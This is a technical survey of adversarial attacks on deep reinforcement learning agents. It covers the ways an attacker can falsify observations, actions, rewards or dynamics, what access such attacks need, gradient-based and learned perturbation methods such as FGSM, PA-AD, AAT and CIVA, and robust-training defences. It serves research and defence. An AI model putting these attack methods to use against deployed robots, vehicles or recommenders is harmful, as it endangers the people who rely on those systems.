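# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents: what attackers can change, what it costs, and what access they need

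## How reinforcement learning works and where an attacker can reach it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and the environment returns a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) lists uses including the games Go and Dota 2, robotics, power grids and financial trading.

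An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with this cycle to make the agent fail or behave in a particular way. The agent under attack is called the victim. The research grew out of work on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that the same kind of change disrupts trained reinforcement learning agents. An attacker also has more ways to interfere with an agent than with a classifier, because an agent acts many times in a row, each action affects what it encounters next, and it learns from signals that the attacker may be able to falsify.

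### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the cycle mathematically as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) writes it as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At each time step t the environment sends the agent a state sₜ, the agent sends back an action aₜ, and the environment returns a reward rₜ₊₁ and the next state sₜ₊₁.

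CartPole, a small task often used for testing, illustrates these parts. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. The problem comes from a paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, and the public software library Gymnasium includes a version of it. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has two actions, 0 to push left and 1 to push right. The transitions follow simple mechanics. The agent earns +1 for every step, including the last, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

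"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. CartPole's four numbers satisfy this assumption because they include both velocities. A single photograph of the cart would not, because it doesn't show which way the pole is moving. Many practical agents have only such partial information. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a more general model, the partially observable MDP. It adds a set of observations X and a function O(x | s), the probability of observing x when the true state is s. This distinction between state and observation matters for attacks because an attacker can falsify what the agent observes without changing the true state.

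### Policies, returns and values

A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. For each state it gives the probability π(a | s) of each action. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, and learning algorithms usually work with a discounted version,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

in which later rewards count for less. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, trained CartPole agents with γ = 0.99. At that setting a perfect episode of 500 steps has a discounted return of about 99.3. For scoring the finished agents they used the plain sum, which has a maximum of 500.

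Two functions express how good a situation is for an agent that follows policy π. The state value Vπ(s) is the expected discounted return from state s. The action value Qπ(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π after that. Qπ(s, a) is therefore the expected value of r + γVπ(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′.

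Suppose that early in an episode, the pole is leaning right and falling further. A push to the right brings the cart back under the pole, and a good policy can then keep the pole balanced for the rest of the episode, so the Q-value of that push is close to 99. If a push to the left would make the pole's fall unavoidable and end the episode after ten steps, its Q-value is about 9.6. An attacker who has these numbers knows which action would reduce the victim's return most. Behzadan and Hsu built a test adversary that makes the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value whenever it intervenes.

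In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the values. Two algorithms recur throughout the literature on attacks. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate Q-values, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a network that outputs the policy. Each update makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and PPO limits how far one update can change the policy.

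### Training and deployment

During training, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and updates its network's parameters. In deployment, the parameters usually stay fixed and the agent only acts. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks corrupt training, while evasion attacks feed misleading inputs to a trained model. Backdoor attacks need control at both stages, because the attacker plants a behaviour during training and later activates it with a chosen signal, called the trigger.

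Two facts about reinforcement learning complicate the division. Agents usually train in simulation, as Schott and colleagues note, so the training environment may be software that the agent's owner did not write. Some agents also keep learning while in use. For example, a recommendation system that updates itself on its users' ratings is still training long after its release.

### What an attacker can change

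A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, sets out the attacker's objective, knowledge and capabilities separately. Capabilities are the easiest to start with because they correspond to parts of the loop between agent and environment. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by the part of the MDP that the attacker alters, and later surveys do much the same.

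Most of the research concerns attacks on observations. The attacker falsifies what the victim observes without changing the environment itself. For example, when the pole leans one degree to the right, the victim receives a reading of one degree to the left. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this with malware in image-processing software or by tampering with a wireless link between a robot and its computer. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, describe the attacker as a rule ν that replaces the true state s with a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), typically a small neighbourhood of s. The victim then chooses its action from π(a | ŝ), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. *WMAttack* (2026), which tests agents that carry a learned model of their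 environment, specifies that the attacker cannot change the environment's dynamics, the rewards, or the victim's parameters or training data. The return changes only because the victim acts on false observations.

An attack on actions comes one step later in the loop. The victim reads the situation correctly and chooses a good action, but the attacker changes the command between the policy and the motor, so better perception doesn't protect the victim. In CartPole, for example, a 1 arrives as a 0. Xiao and colleagues mention a compromised actuator and a weakness in a Bluetooth link as possible routes.

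Rewards matter only while the victim is learning, because a finished policy does not take them as input. During training, they are the agent's only information about its task. DQN moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, s′. A false r therefore enters the estimate for s, and then the estimates for the states that lead to s. If an attacker changed CartPole's rewards to give +1 only when the cart was left of centre, a competent agent would learn to balance the pole on the left.

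An attacker who changes the transitions changes the environment itself. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of a road surface with different properties under a self-driving car and a robot whose weight someone has redistributed. In CartPole, the equivalent would be a heavier pole or friction on the track. An attack during deployment makes the victim act under mechanics it never trained on, while an attack during training makes it learn a policy for the wrong mechanics. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use small changes to the dynamics to guide a learning agent towards behaviour the attacker chooses.

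When several agents share an environment, an attacker may not need to tamper with anything. In a two-player game, the victim's next state depends on both players' moves, so whoever controls the opponent influences the victim simply by playing. An adversarial policy is an opponent's policy trained to make the victim fail. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) trains such opponents, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so with specially designed rewards, without modifying the environment. Yamabe and colleagues also use "adversarial policy" for a different attack, their rule ν for falsifying observations, which requires the ability to alter the victim's inputs rather than just take part in the game.

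Wu and colleagues add the victim's model as a target, since an attacker might modify its structure or parameters directly. NIST also lists control of the model and of its source code among an attacker's possible capabilities.

### Lowering the return or choosing the behaviour

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the victim's return in any way possible, while in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the victim do something the attacker has chosen. Yamabe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns reward for quick and safe journeys. An untargeted attacker would try to cause an accident anywhere along the route. A targeted attacker might make the car slow down at a particular crossing to create congestion, or steer it towards a shop that would profit. In a recommendation system, an untargeted attack produces bad suggestions, while a targeted one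 promotes the attacker's products.

The two aims lead to different optimisation problems. Let π∘ν be the behaviour that results when the victim's policy π receives false states from the rule ν. An untargeted attacker picks the ν that minimises the expected return of π∘ν. The targeted attacker of Yamabe and colleagues picks the ν that minimises

D(π∘ν, π_tgt)

where π_tgt is the target policy, the behaviour the attacker wants, and D measures how far apart two policies are. The victim's reward appears nowhere in that expression, so a targeted attack can succeed completely without costing the victim anything. An attacker might want the cart in CartPole to spend its time one unit left of centre. The victim could oblige, balance the pole for 500 steps and collect the full 500 points, and its adversarial regret (the unattacked agent's return minus the attacked agent's) would be zero.

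Some attacks fit neither description neatly. Ilahi and colleagues describe an "enchanting" attack, which lures the victim into a state the attacker has chosen. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attack robot controllers that must earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. Their attacker tries to raise that cost. They note that earlier work found that such a controller can break its safety limits under attack with no drop in reward.

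"Targeted" also has an older sense from image classification, where it means pushing an input towards one chosen wrong label. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is forcing one chosen action at one step, which can serve either aim. Behzadan and Hsu's adversary, for example, forces a specific action every time it intervenes, but only to ruin the return.

### What the attacker knows about the victim

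A white-box attacker knows the victim's parameters and can calculate how any small change in the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters but can observe the victim's outputs or query it, which means submitting inputs and seeing the resulting outputs. Querying provides more information than observing because the attacker chooses the inputs.

How much a black-box attacker can learn depends heavily on which of the policy's outputs the attacker sees. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), the attacker sees the probability that the policy assigns to each action. In the black-box setting of Yamabe and colleagues, the attacker sees only the action taken. Suppose a CartPole policy, which always takes its most probable action, gives "push right" a probability of 0.62. The attacker alters the angle reading slightly, and the probability falls to 0.60. The attacker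 now knows which direction works and can keep going until the probability drops below 0.5 and the policy pushes left. An attacker who saw only actions would have seen "push right" both times and learned almost nothing.

Xiao and colleagues use small differences of this kind to estimate the gradient (the direction of steepest change) without knowing the parameters. The basic method takes two queries for each number in the input, so it needs eight for CartPole's four readings and 20,000 for a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image. To reduce the number of queries, they also developed a way to sample only part of the image.

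A no-box attacker sees none of the victim's outputs, including its actions. Yamabe and colleagues let this attacker see the states that go into the policy. Those states can still reveal the actions. Inkawhich and colleagues observe that in the video game Breakout, the paddle's movement from one frame to the next shows what the agent did.

Papers define these labels differently. The "black-box" attacker in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* has no access to the victim's network but can use the training environment, for instance its simulator. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. NIST adds a "gray-box" range for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* calls attackers white-box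 when they receive some combination of the victim's actions, value estimates and internal activations, though actions alone would count as black-box access elsewhere. At best, these labels describe the attacker's view of the victim, and they don't specify what the attacker can do with the victim's environment.

### Running, reading and altering the training environment

"Access to the environment" can mean three different things, and a person may have any one of them without the others.

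Interaction access is the ability to run the victim's environment, or a copy of it, to practise an attack or train models. A rival who uses the same public simulator has it. In Gymnasium, `reset()` starts an episode and `step()` carries out an action, according to the *Basic Usage* page. The rival can call both as often as computing time allows and learn how carts and poles behave in general, but learns nothing about the victim's own training run this way.

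Read access is the ability to observe a given signal in the victim's training, as an eavesdropper might. Inkawhich and colleagues describe a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server running the agent. The server sends the chosen actions back on a separate channel, and the rewards may come from somewhere else. Encryption may protect only some of these channels, so Inkawhich and colleagues classify eavesdroppers by what they can observe: states alone, states and rewards, states and actions, or all three. Their eavesdropper listens to an agent that has already finished training, but intercepting the same signals during training would count as read access to it. Unlike an attacker who can run the environment, an eavesdropper cannot test what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action.

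Write access is the ability to alter a given signal in the victim's training. A simulator's developer could have it, because the victim learns from the states and rewards that the developer's code returns, and a malicious simulator can use these to plant a backdoor. The code can inspect and change the signals on the victim's computer without sending any data to the developer. Write access can also be narrow. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* considers a user who deliberately gives false rewards to a system that learns from user feedback. This user can alter the rewards from their own sessions and perhaps nothing else.

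An attacker who falsifies a deployed agent's observations also alters a signal, but has no write access to the training, which is already over.

### Preparing an attack and carrying it out

Many attacks need one kind of access beforehand and another while they run. Ilahi and colleagues describe an early attack on DQN that has two phases. In the first, the attacker trains a network on an adversarial reward to work out how the victim should act to serve the attacker's goal, and creates a replica of the victim's network. In the second, the attacker crafts false inputs that push the victim to act that way.

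The replica is a surrogate, a model that can stand in for the victim because it learns the same task. An attacker who cannot train a surrogate may instead use a proxy, a model that learns a related task, such as predicting the next frame of a game. The attacker can use either model to design perturbations before trying them on the victim.

In the attack by Fan and colleagues, the attacker prepares by collecting 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, about 6,000 steps in all, and running a matching environment for two rounds of 6,000 steps each, with access to its task rewards. The attacker uses this data to train a surrogate policy, a model of the dynamics and an estimate of which states are unsafe, then freezes all three. During the attack, the attacker reads the current observation, refines a small change to it in 25 steps using only the frozen models, and passes the altered observation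 to the victim. The attacker never queries the victim or sees its parameters, and receives no reward or safety signal during the attack.

The table compares this attack with three others. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), the attacker trains a separate agent to alter the victim's commands.

| Attack | Access while preparing | What the attacker alters while carrying it out |
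|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Recorded safe episodes, plus interaction access to a matching environment and its rewards | Observations |
| *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies* | A working copy or surrogate of the victim, and the environment | Actions |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Eavesdropping on states and, in some versions, on actions or rewards; no interaction access | Observations |
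| Yamabe and colleagues, no-box version | Demonstrations of the target behaviour, plus the victim itself, running on false observations with its actions hidden | Observations |

The "no-box" label in the last row leaves out the attacker's need for access to the victim. The attacker of Yamabe and colleagues never sees an action, but it learns by feeding false states to the real victim and observing the environment's next state. Fan and colleagues class this as an attack that queries the victim, since they count every run of the victim's policy during the attacker's training as a query.

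An attacker can also do nearly all of the work up front. Ilahi and colleagues describe a "universal mask" attack, in which the attacker computes a single perturbation at the start and adds it to every later observation. The attacker still needs a way to alter the victim's inputs throughout the attack, but has nothing more to compute.

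## Perturbing what the agent observes

An attacker who could show the victim any observation could hide all useful information from it. Researchers therefore restrict the attacker to small changes and measure their size with a norm, which turns a list of changes into a single number.

### Norms and the limit ε

Write η for the perturbation, the list of changes η₁, …, η_d to the d numbers in an observation. Most papers use one of two norms:

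‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ|  and  ‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + … + η_d²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single reading, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the true and false observations. If an attacker adds 0.03 to CartPole's position reading, subtracts 0.04 from the velocity and leaves the other two readings alone, the L∞ norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is 0.05. The limit is ε (epsilon), so the permitted set B(s) contains every observation within distance ε of the true state s.

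How much an attacker can change under a limit ε depends on the norm used to measure the change. Agents that play Atari video games, the usual test for learning from images, often receive the last four frames as 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit of 0.001 lets the attacker change every number by up to 0.001. Changing them all by that amount gives an L2 norm of 0.168, but an attacker limited only by that L2 norm could instead change a single pixel by 0.168. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* matches limits in this way and also uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The matching L1 limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

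### The fast gradient sign method

The 2017 attack on Atari agents used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from image classification. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a linear function g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d as far as possible without changing any input by more than ε. Changing input i by ηᵢ changes g by wᵢηᵢ, so the attacker should move each input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, setting ηᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ). The total change is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which grows with the number of inputs. Changes too small to see can therefore add up in a network with 28,224 inputs.

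A neural network is not linear, but over short distances the attacker can treat it as if it were, with the gradient in place of w. A classifier has a loss J(x, y), which measures how badly its output for image x fits the correct label y. The attacker raises the loss with

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

and needs only one gradient calculation per image.

A policy has no correct labels, so the attacker uses the victim's preferred action, a*, as the label, assuming that a well-trained victim usually prefers good actions. The loss becomes −log π(a* | x), and raising it makes a* less probable. A DQN victim picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change in the input rarely alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, a smooth function that gives higher values more probability, and differentiates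 those. The victim still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a CartPole policy computes z = 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 8x₃ + 2x₄ from four rescaled readings, gives "push right" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and takes the more probable action. At z = 0.4, that probability is 0.60. With ε = 0.05, FGSM lowers every reading by 0.05, so z falls by 0.05 × (0.5 + 1 + 8 + 2) = 0.575, to −0.175. The probability drops to 0.46, and the agent pushes left.

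*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports tests on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using agents trained with DQN, or with TRPO and A3C, which learn a policy directly. In many cases, an L∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the return by at least half. DQN agents were generally the most vulnerable. For the same ε, L1 perturbations did the most damage, and in Pong they added a fake ball below the real one. Kos and Song (2017) also fooled a Pong agent with FGSM in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*.

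The size of these perturbations affects who could deliver them. An ordinary 8-bit greyscale image has 256 levels, so one level is about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a change of 0.001 disappears when software rounds the image to those levels. The attacker would probably have to alter the numbers inside the victim's software, after it has converted the image, rather than tamper with the camera or the image file.

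### Why the worst step may not give the worst episode

FGSM attacks each observation separately. Suppose a delivery robot makes two decisions. It first chooses between a corridor and a narrow bridge, and this choice earns no reward. In the corridor, every action earns 5. On the bridge, going straight earns 10 and turning loses 20. Without an attack, the robot crosses the bridge and earns 10. The attacker can perturb either observation enough to switch the robot's decision.

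An FGSM attacker starts by pushing the robot away from its preferred action, the bridge. The robot enters the corridor instead, where nothing more can go wrong, and earns 5. An attacker who forces the action with the lowest Q-value also sends the robot into the corridor, because the corridor has a Q-value of 5 and the bridge has 10. Those Q-values are based on the robot acting well afterwards, which the attacker intends to prevent. An attacker who plans ahead lets the robot take the bridge and then makes it turn, which gives a return of −20.

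Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call step-by-step attackers "myopic" and prove that the common methods of this kind can miss the strongest attack. (An attacker may also choose to perturb only some steps, which is a separate question from how to perturb them.)

### The attacker's own decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the planning problem a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It adds the permitted set B(s) to an ordinary MDP. As before, the victim sees a false state ŝ while the true state s is unchanged. For a fixed victim policy π, the lowest value the attacker can force satisfies

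V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r + γV(s′)]

The V(s′) on the right is the value under further attack, which the myopic attacker ignores. In the robot example, with γ = 1, the bridge has V = −20 and the corridor has V = 5, so the attacker minimizes the value at the start by letting the robot onto the bridge.

This equation describes an MDP in which the attacker is the agent and the victim is part of the environment. The states are the true states, the actions are the false observations, and the reward is the negative of the victim's reward. An optimal attacker therefore exists, and if the victim has no memory, that attacker needs to know only the current true state.

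The attacker can also learn what perturbations to make by ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a network to output a perturbation, which the attacker trims to fit B(s). This attack needs no gradients from the victim, but the attacker has to run the victim in its environment and receive the rewards. On two simulated walking robots, earlier attacks made the victim stop moving, while the learned attack made it run backwards and collect a large negative return.

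A better neural network would not necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues (2021) also built a small grid world in which the agent used an exact table of values instead of a network. Its optimal policy reached the target every time. When the attacker could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, the same policy repeatedly led the agent into a trap, because it was optimal only if the observations were true.

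### PA-AD: choosing a direction, then computing the pixels

Learning the perturbation directly becomes difficult with images. In an Atari game, the attacker's network has to output 28,224 numbers at each step, although the victim chooses among at most 18 actions. PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), an attack by Sun and colleagues, uses this difference to split the task in two.

A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, observes the true state and chooses how to shift the victim's action probabilities. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, the director chooses which action it should take instead. An "actor" then uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation within ε that pushes the victim as far as possible in that direction. After the victim acts, the director receives the negative of the victim's reward. In Pong, the director might learn that "down" is the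 most harmful move in a given state, and the actor would compute the pixel changes that make the victim prefer "down".

The director does the long-term planning in a small space, and the actor solves a one-step problem much like an attack on a classifier. Sun and colleagues prove that if the director finds an optimal policy for its own decision process, the resulting attack is optimal. The proof assumes the actor finds the best perturbation each time, but in practice the actor only approximates it. PA-AD also needs white-box access, unlike the learned attack of 2021.

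The table gives average returns from Sun and colleagues, all with L∞ limits. Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that earn reward for running.

| Task and victim | ε | No attack | Strongest step-by-step attack | Learned attack (2021) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
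| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, PPO | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The 2021 attack barely affected the Atari agents because it did not converge in the training time that PA-AD needed. It did better than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, whose state has only 17 numbers. As expected from theory, the difference is largest in tasks with large observations, but on Seaquest planning gained little over a good step-by-step attack.

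### Perturbations linked over time

PA-AD computes each perturbation from the current state. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (AAT) also uses the preceding states, actions and perturbations. The attacker first records attacked episodes and estimates each perturbation's advantage, meaning how much more it harms the victim than a typical perturbation in that situation. The attacker then bounds each estimate A with the formula A/(1 + λ|A|), so that errors about unfamiliar states have little effect. Finally, a transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns to produce high-advantage perturbations, using windows of the last 5, 10 and 20 steps to capture both short and long patterns.

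In Breakout, with an L2 limit and white-box access, AAT cut a PPO agent's return from 427 to 7. The next best attack left it at 34, and FGSM left it at 41. Against DQN, AAT left the return at 6.6, about the same as a rival method's 6.4. Once trained, AAT produces a perturbation in a single pass, which took 1.6 milliseconds per frame in Pong, compared with 5.3 for FGSM. In a football game, FGSM tended to make the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make them pass it to an opponent.

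AAT's effect depended heavily on the recordings used to train it. When the attacker trained it on episodes in which FGSM had already cut the return by more than 80%, a DQN agent's score in Seaquest fell from 2,385 to 360. With recordings of random perturbations, the score fell only to 2,326. The link between perturbations may not be what makes AAT strong. The SA-MDP analysis shows that if the victim has no memory and its input captures the whole state, the best attacker needs no memory either. In that case, remembering earlier perturbations cannot increase the maximum damage, though it may help the attacker find a strong attack from limited data.

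Sun and colleagues found PA-AD stronger than FGSM's objective in Breakout, but in the AAT tests PA-AD was weaker than FGSM against all four white-box victims. Training time, norms and implementation can all change the ranking, so one paper's table is weak evidence that one attack is generally better than another.

### Victims that remember

Past observations matter more when the agent has a memory. DreamerV3, for example, learns a model of its environment and keeps an internal state that it updates with every image. A false frame changes the action only through this state, and later frames can weaken its effect. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a white-box attack designed for such agents.

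The attack uses the victim's critic, the part of the network that estimates future return. Before the attack, the attacker runs the victim normally and computes 600 perturbations, one per frame, that lower the critic's estimate. Each takes eight steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small gradient steps and trims the perturbation to the limit after each one. An image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, but the perturbations lie mostly along a few shared directions. The attacker extracts the 32 strongest with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of data.

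During the attack, the attacker only has to choose 32 coefficients per frame. Eight more gradient steps give a new set α*, and the attacker blends it with the last one:

αₜ = 0.75αₜ₋₁ + 0.25α*

The perturbation combines the 32 patterns, weighted by αₜ. When each pixel could change by at most 24 grey levels (an L∞ limit of 24/255), CIVA cut the return on a simulated walking task from 952 to 704, while the best of five rival attacks cut it to 731. In Pong, CIVA cut the score from 21 to 3, and the best rival cut it to 7.

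Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. Replacing the critic's patterns with 32 random ones reduced the drop on the walking task from 26% to 7%. Searching over all the pixels instead of using patterns gave a drop of 13%. Removing the blending increased the drop slightly, to 27%, but made the perturbation change almost three times as much from frame to frame. The damage therefore comes from the choice of patterns, and the blending mainly makes the attack smoother.

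PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to −21 with ε = 0.0002. In the CIVA tests, it lowered DreamerV3's score only from 21 to 17, with a limit about 470 times as large. The victim's memory may explain part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues also restricted every attack to a few gradient steps per frame and to signals it could differentiate through the victim. This may have weakened PA-AD, whose director normally learns from rewards. They tested only DreamerV3, with five episodes per attack. CIVA also needs the critic, which an agent's owner may not ship with a deployed policy because it is used mainly for training.

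A victim with memory could also notice when its observations don't fit together. A cart that was on the left a moment ago cannot now be on the far right. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, study what happens when both sides use the past and each adapts to the other. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. (The "epsilon" in their title is the tolerance of the solution, not the size of the perturbation.)

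Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that a memoryless victim may have no policy that is best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that this can also be true of a victim with memory. But an equilibrium exists for any given distribution of starting states, and they give an algorithm that approximates it. The algorithm treats each step as two moves, a report by the attacker and an action by the victim, and tightens upper and lower bounds on the value until they nearly meet.

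Giving both sides memory can help either the attacker or the victim. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the victim's expected return is 0.25 when both sides are memoryless and 0 when both have memory, because the attacker can adapt its false reports to the victim's first action. In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, the victim earned about 0.76 when both were memoryless and 0.82 when both had memory, compared with 0.86 with no attack. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to make the starting position in Freeway uncertain, because otherwise the victim could follow a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, and no false observation could affect it.

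Their Freeway game lasts only 12 decisions. On randomly generated games, adding two steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30, and a 10-step game with 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds. Exact solutions are therefore infeasible for full-length episodes, so for now researchers have to test large agents against whatever attacks they can find.

### Training victims to withstand false observations

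The obvious defence is to attack the agent while it learns. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on FGSM perturbations and found it more resistant to FGSM. The approach has not worked well against stronger attacks. After Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with attacks on half the training steps, its return without any attack was 174, compared with 3,168 after normal training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to perturbations compounding over an episode, so that a strong attack can make the task impossible to learn, while the agent learns little from a weak one.

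Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead discouraged the policy from changing its actions within B(s) by adding a training penalty that grows with the largest difference between π(a | s) and π(a | ŝ) over all ŝ in B(s). In Pong, a ten-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of one grey level lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, while the agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, ordinary PPO scored 884 under the strongest of five attacks, and the penalised version, SA-PPO, scored 6,074.

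A theorem motivates the penalty. The most that an attacker can take from the victim's value is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R| · D

where D is the largest change in the victim's action probabilities that a permitted observation can cause. In CartPole, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the number in front of D is 19,802. Since the discounted return cannot exceed 100, the bound guarantees nothing unless D is below about 0.005. The theorem supports the idea of a stable policy, but the evidence that SA-PPO is robust comes from the attacks it withstood.

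Stronger attacks later changed that evidence. Zhang and colleagues (2021) alternated between training the victim and training a learned attacker, a method called ATLA, and gave the victim a memory. Sun and colleagues did the same with PA-AD as the attacker and called it PA-ATLA. The table shows the agents' average returns on Ant with ε = 0.15. The ATLA agent in the table was also trained with the penalty from SA-PPO.

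| Victim | No attack | Learned attack (2021) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

SA-PPO and ATLA looked robust until researchers tested them with PA-AD. An attack gives only an upper bound on the victim's worst-case return, so PA-ATLA's 2,986 is the lowest return found so far, and another attack might lower it further. AAT, for example, reduced the score of a Pong agent trained with the SA-MDP penalty from 19 to −8. That drop may partly reflect a mismatch, since AAT limits perturbations by their L2 norm and Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed their tests around L∞.

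According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the earlier versions of training in turns also needed twice as many training steps and worked only with algorithms that discard old experience. *TCRL* (2026) adapts the training to a newer threat, perturbations linked over time, for agents that must respect a safety limit.

The agent can also defend itself when it acts. In belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, the agent tracks all the possible true states that fit its observations and actions so far. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value across those states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The robot from the earlier example would choose the corridor if it could not tell "straight" from "turn" on the bridge, because 5 is better than a possible −20.

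This method uses the worst-case rule in both training and deployment. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested each trained set of Q-values with and without the rule. On two grid worlds and CartPole, most of the protection came from applying the rule in deployment. Agents that were attacked in training but took the action with the highest Q-value in deployment did about as well under attack as ordinary Q-learning agents. The finding covers small tasks and agents that act on Q-values, so it does not contradict the results for SA-PPO.

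In CartPole, the defended agent has to check 16 candidate states before each action, and on one of the grid worlds it was too cautious when nobody was attacking. It also has to know ε, or an upper limit on it, and in the CartPole and continuous grid tests it used the environment's true dynamics to work out which states were possible. An attacker who exceeds the assumed ε can push the true state outside the set of states the agent considers, and the agent would then guard against the wrong ones.

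## How large, how frequent and how detectable an attack is

The limit ε caps the size of each change. It leaves open how many readings the attacker changes, how often, and whether the false observations still fit together. If ηₜ is the perturbation at step t, an attack has at least four measures:

- the largest change to any reading, max ‖ηₜ‖∞
- the number of readings changed at a step, often called the L0 norm
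- the share of steps at which ηₜ is not zero
- the distance between what the victim experiences over whole episodes and what it would normally experience

Which of two attacks is larger can depend on which of these measures is used. FGSM with ε = 0.001 can change every number in an Atari agent's input, while turning one black pixel white changes a single number by 1,000 times as much.

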